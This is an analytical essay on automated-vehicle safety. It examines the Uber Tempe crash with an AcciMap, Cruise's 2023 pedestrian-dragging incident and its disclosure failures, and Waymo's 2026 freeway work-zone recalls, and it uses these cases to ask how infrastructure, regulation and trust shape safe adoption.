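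Total deaths can fall while deaths rise among some people. In another invented example, 100 people die in a city's crashes, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 on foot. Automated vehicles cut deaths in vehicles by 30% and raise deaths on foot by 20%, so 56 people die in vehicles and 24 on foot. Total deaths fall by a fifth, which passes the 10% test, but four more pedestrians die, and they had no say in the decision. A city could prevent this by requiring the vehicles to be safer for each group separately. Waymo would do well on such a test, since its reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians is larger than its overall reduction.

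Step 3 is plausible because some faults appear only at scale, as Waymo found during San Francisco's power cut. But a single city gains little from going early, because a company can apply what it learns in Phoenix to its cars everywhere else. Allen's willingness to let others go first was therefore reasonable for Washington, but if every city did the same, none would have a record to learn from.

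Whether step 4 holds depends on how long a setback lasts. Suppose that after the first decade automated vehicles would drive 30% of miles and be 90% safer than people, preventing 10,800 deaths a year. If an early disaster delayed those benefits by two years, 21,600 more people would die, slightly more than the 20,000 that early deployment had saved. Early deployment would still save more lives on average unless such a disaster was almost certain. If the setback lasted ten years, a 19% chance of disaster would be enough to cancel the expected gain.

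The clearest real case is Cruise. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran into her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow. Cruise's failure did not stop the industry, perhaps because regulators could distinguish between the two companies.

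Smaller failures can also affect places where they did not happen. In the letter introducing his bill, Allen wrote that some people doubted the safety of automated vehicles because of cars disabled by a power cut and a car that had passed a stopped school bus. Neither incident happened in Washington.

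## How infrastructure, regulation and trust act on each other

The debate in Washington showed that a failure can affect places the car never visited. Its causes can also lie far from the street, for example in a company's staffing or a state's permit policy. Accident investigators have methods for tracing these causes.

### Tracing an accident through a system

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced one such method, AcciMap, in the late 1990s. An investigator starts with the harm and works upwards through six levels, from equipment and surroundings to government policy. The investigator places each contributing event or decision on a diagram at the level where it happened, and draws an arrow to whatever it made more likely. Rasmussen thought the upper levels mattered because everyone in an organisation is under pressure to save money and effort. Each saving may look harmless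 to the person who makes it, but the savings together can use up the margin of safety.

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how infrastructure, regulation and trust act on each other. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 110 metres away. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

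The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. Braking immediately would not have prevented the collision but might have roughly halved the impact speed. At about 44 miles per hour, a car on a dry road needs under 30 metres of full braking to stop, so the software could have stopped the car in time if it had identified the danger sooner.

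| AcciMap level | What contributed to the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| Government | Arizona's governor had invited companies to test on public roads under few conditions |
| Regulators | The state did not check how companies kept their tests safe, and federal safety reports were voluntary |
| Company management | Uber had no formal safety plan for the tests and had cut the crew from two people per car to one |
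| Operations | Supervisors could review video of the operators but rarely did |
| People and events | The operator was watching a phone, and Herzberg was crossing away from a marked crossing |
| Equipment and surroundings | The software lost track of her, Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, and brick paths on the median led towards the road |

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

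The evidence for the arrows in such a diagram varies in strength. Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, which is good evidence that disabling the brake mattered. Nobody ran a comparable test of what a second crew member would have done. The evidence for a link to Arizona's policy is weaker still, since a state official reviewing Uber's plans might have missed the software's problem with pedestrians. An AcciMap does not show these differences unless the investigator adds them, and two investigators can draw different maps of the same crash.

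*Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton et al., 2019) used the Tempe crash to compare AcciMap with other methods. The choice of method affects which remedies an investigator considers. Investigators who look only at the operator will probably recommend better discipline. If they also examine higher levels of the system, they can ask why Uber relied on a single tired or bored person after disabling the automatic braking that could have covered for that person's lapse.

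Carl Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) reanalysed the public investigation reports and grouped the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The epistemic domain, which concerns what people know, is easy to overlook in a diagram of events. Uber had video that would have revealed distracted operators, but supervisors rarely watched it, so the company did not know how poorly its last safeguard was working.

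Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber stopped all testing, resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December and agreed to sell its automated-driving unit in 2020. Yet Waymo opened a paid taxi service in Phoenix's suburbs, including Tempe, within nine months of Herzberg's death. It used the same roads under much the same state rules, while surveys showed that more Americans had become afraid of the technology.

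### Cruise and the missing part of the story

The technical fault in Cruise's October 2023 crash came after the car had first hit the pedestrian. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her along, when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and estimated that, without the correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test-driving would have been unlikely to reveal such a rare fault.

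Infrastructure had little to do with the crash, which happened at an ordinary city junction with working signals. A better map or data link would not have helped the car detect the person underneath it.

Cruise's dealings with regulators made matters worse. The DMV said that when Cruise staff met its officials the next day, they showed video only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to play the video without describing what it showed, but that a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, though more than 100 employees already knew about it.

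The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. After halting its cars nationwide, Cruise resumed supervised driving in a few cities but never restarted its driverless taxi service. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors ended its funding the following month, citing the cost of growth and stronger competition. The suspension probably contributed, since it had left Cruise with no fares and a large bill, but General Motors might have withdrawn anyway.

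### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the company had already worked out protocols with the California Highway Patrol and that the California Public Utilities Commission had approved freeway driving in March 2024. Waymo co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana expected passengers to worry more about giving up control at 65 miles per hour than at lower speeds.

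The first serious problem was road works. Waymo's technical account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 13 entries into work zones on three dates. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

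Waymo said its cars entered the Bay Area work zones because the software sometimes failed to recognise the work zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. As a simplified example of the second fault, suppose the software gives each possible path a penalty and takes the path with the lowest one. If passing close to a lorry adds a penalty of 60 and crossing a line of cones adds 50, the car will drive through the cones. Raising the penalty for cones to 500 would prevent this, but the car might then brake sharply for a single cone blown into an open lane.

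One passenger "felt utterly helpless" as the car drove through cones and away from the police, Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. Waymo offered a frightened rider three free rides, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

Waymo halted freeway rides in May. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports the company's statement that its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have navigated about 380,000 zones in the 38 days from the first listed entry to the last, with one wrong entry for every 29,000 zones. This ratio understates the risk on freeways, because most of those zones were presumably on city streets, while all the listed entries were on freeways, where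 higher speeds make mistakes more dangerous.

The recall covered 3,871 cars. On 16 June, Waymo began installing new software meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but the public had to wait until late July. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reports that Phoenix came first.

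Three cars entered the Burlingame closure on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED that the incidents had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

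Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, which covered 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes and that Waymo had no final fix by late November.

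The infrastructure was in place but hard for the software to use. Signs marked the closed ramps in Phoenix and cones marked the closed lanes in the Bay Area, which would usually be enough for a human driver. A work-zone data feed might have kept the cars away from the planned closures, but it could not have conveyed what the patrol officers on Interstate 280 wanted.

Waymo's return also shows how little a short trial can prove. The listed entries before the recall fell on three dates in about six months of public service, or one date every two months. Counting dates is safer than counting cars because entries on the same date may well share a cause, as the same software is likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. If the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, Waymo would have needed about six months without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Even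 if the new software had changed nothing, Waymo would have had about a 22% chance of going three months without an entry.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, an effect influences its own cause. Some loops amplify a change, as when a larger fleet earns money that pays for more cars. Others counteract it, as when a larger fleet has more incidents and regulators then limit its size. The three cases give evidence for several loops, but at least one link in each loop is conjecture.

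Using automated vehicles produces revenue and evidence of faults, but it is less certain that the evidence leads to lasting corrections. Waymo learned about its freeway fault by driving on freeways, and it changed its software within weeks. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a similar problem with school buses. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's 2025 correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the company said it had installed the new software everywhere. The incidents had not stopped, though more people may have been looking for violations by then.

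The link through revenue is also conjecture. Fares bring in money, but Cruise and Waymo both depended on rich parent companies. Waymo might have kept improving for years without making a profit, and Cruise's improvements ended when General Motors stopped funding it.

**Regulators tighten permits after failures.** In August 2023, two months before the suspension, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. With Waymo, the DMV cited the repeated work-zone entries. The link between failures and permits is well supported in both cases because the DMV gave its reasons.

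Regulators do not tighten every permit after a failure. On 14 August 2026, two months after the freeway recall, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a much larger service area for Waymo. The commission was reviewing a passenger safety plan, not how the cars behave around cones. The November order was also narrow and left city streets open. This evidence does not establish whether one company's failure also leads regulators to restrict its competitors, but Waymo kept growing in San Francisco after Cruise lost its permits.

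**Permits limit use, and so limit evidence.** Waymo applied on 28 January to operate in a larger area and waited six and a half months for an answer. In July, Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported that the delay prevented the company from expanding within the state and from charging for rides in its new vehicle, the Ojai. Permits therefore have a direct and easily observed effect on use and revenue.

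A restriction can also keep a company from gathering the evidence it needs to get the restriction lifted. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can handle work zones and emergency vehicles, but the order covers driverless testing as well as driverless rides. Waymo can still test in simulation and with specialists at the wheel. A specialist who takes over at every doubtful moment prevents harm, but Waymo then has to simulate what the software would have done next. It is uncertain whether such evidence will satisfy the DMV.

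**Disclosure affects regulators' trust.** A regulator depends on companies for most of what it knows about their cars. If it catches a company leaving out something important, it has reason to doubt the company's other reports. Cruise's suspension supports this link, since misrepresentation was one of the DMV's stated grounds. Waymo's case is also consistent with it, because the company described its freeway entries date by date and kept its permits for other streets.

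The comparison cannot show how much candour mattered, because the Cruise crash seriously injured someone and Waymo reported no injuries from its freeway incidents. A better test would compare how regulators responded to incidents of similar severity when companies reported them promptly and fully and when they did not. If the penalties were the same, candour would matter less than the Cruise case suggests, and companies would have less reason to be candid.

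Information disclosed to a regulator does not automatically reach the public. The DMV's freeway order, for example, took effect six days before a newspaper revealed it. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that companies could earn more trust by being open about their systems' limits and the people who help behind the scenes. That may be right in the long run, but the three cases do not test it.

**Failures reduce passengers' trust.** This loop has the least support. The freeway incidents frightened some passengers, but Waymo's reported ridership was more than half a million trips a week in both June and November. Rounding could conceal a slowdown, and because the company was also expanding, new passengers may have replaced others who left. Freeway rides fell to zero, but that was because Waymo stopped offering them.

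### The three readings of "determine"

Waymo's early growth around Phoenix is evidence against the strict claim that infrastructure, regulation and trust are each necessary for safe adoption. Arizona had just shown how little it supervised testing, and many Americans were afraid of the technology, but Waymo developed a service there whose crash record compares well with human drivers'. Arizona's light rules did not prevent Waymo from operating safely, but they left the public with little protection from less careful companies. The three factors are still necessary in a weaker sense, since a taxi service needs passable roads, legal permission to run and enough willing passengers.

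The evidence is weaker for the claim that infrastructure, regulation and trust are sufficient for adoption. Before its freeway service failed, Waymo had approval from California's regulators, protocols with the Highway Patrol, well-marked roads and many regular passengers, but its cars still drove into closed lanes.

A defender of the claim could answer that the infrastructure was inadequate because no reliable notice of the closures reached the cars, or that the regulation was inadequate because it let the cars return too soon. Either may be true, but if every failure counts as proof that some condition was inadequate, no failure can disprove the claim. Testing it would require defining "adequate" beforehand, for example as notice of every planned closure in a standard format at least an hour before work begins.

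The claim of influence fits all three cases, but some influences are much stronger than others. Losing its permit can stop a service within a day. A closure notice reduces one kind of risk, and passengers' distrust had no visible effect on whether any of the three programmes continued.

### Which factor set the limit?

One way to look for the limiting factor is to ask whether improving one thing alone would have prevented the failure.

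| Case | Better software | Better infrastructure | Better-calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes | Possibly, with a crossing where people wanted to cross | Probably, since an attentive operator had time to act |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Yes, for the dragging | No | No |
| Waymo, freeways, 2026 | Yes | Probably for the planned closures in Phoenix | No, since passengers were not supervising |

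More competent software would have prevented the main harm or danger in every row, so it is the best single answer for these cases. In Tempe, though, if either good software or an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg, then both had to fail for her to die, and calling one of them "the" cause is partly a choice about whom to hold responsible. Other factors also affected what happened to the services afterwards. Cruise corrected its software within weeks and still did not get its driverless service back.

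The choice of cases also biases the result towards software. All three began with a car doing something wrong on the road, so a fault in the driving was almost guaranteed. But legal and political barriers kept Waymo from opening a driverless service in Washington and New York, and during the San Francisco power cut the limit was the number of people available to answer the cars' requests. A study of places without automated vehicles would probably find software at fault much less often than a study of crashes.

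### Does "everything interacts" explain anything?

An engineer might object that this approach is uninformative. Any accident involves equipment, managers and a government, so a diagram that includes them all cannot be wrong, and it may distract people from the faulty line of code. The Cruise case partly supports this objection, because the car misidentified a collision, and a six-level AcciMap would add little to explaining why it moved again.

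The approach is useful only when it identifies particular links and rules others out, as it does for the aftermath of the Cruise crash. Cruise corrected the software fault but remained without a driverless service, at least partly because it had given regulators an incomplete account of the crash. The approach also rules out poor roads as the reason for Cruise's collapse, since Waymo continued to operate on the same streets.

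A systems explanation should also yield testable predictions. Waymo's freeway problem has two plausible explanations, which lead to different predictions. If the main weakness is that the cars lack advance information about closures, they should wrongly enter closures listed in a data feed much less often than unlisted ones. If the main weakness is how the software weighs cones against other hazards, they should enter both kinds about equally often, provided they actually drive up to them. Waymo could check this with its own records and supervised test drives before it asks the DMV to let its driverless cars back on the freeway.
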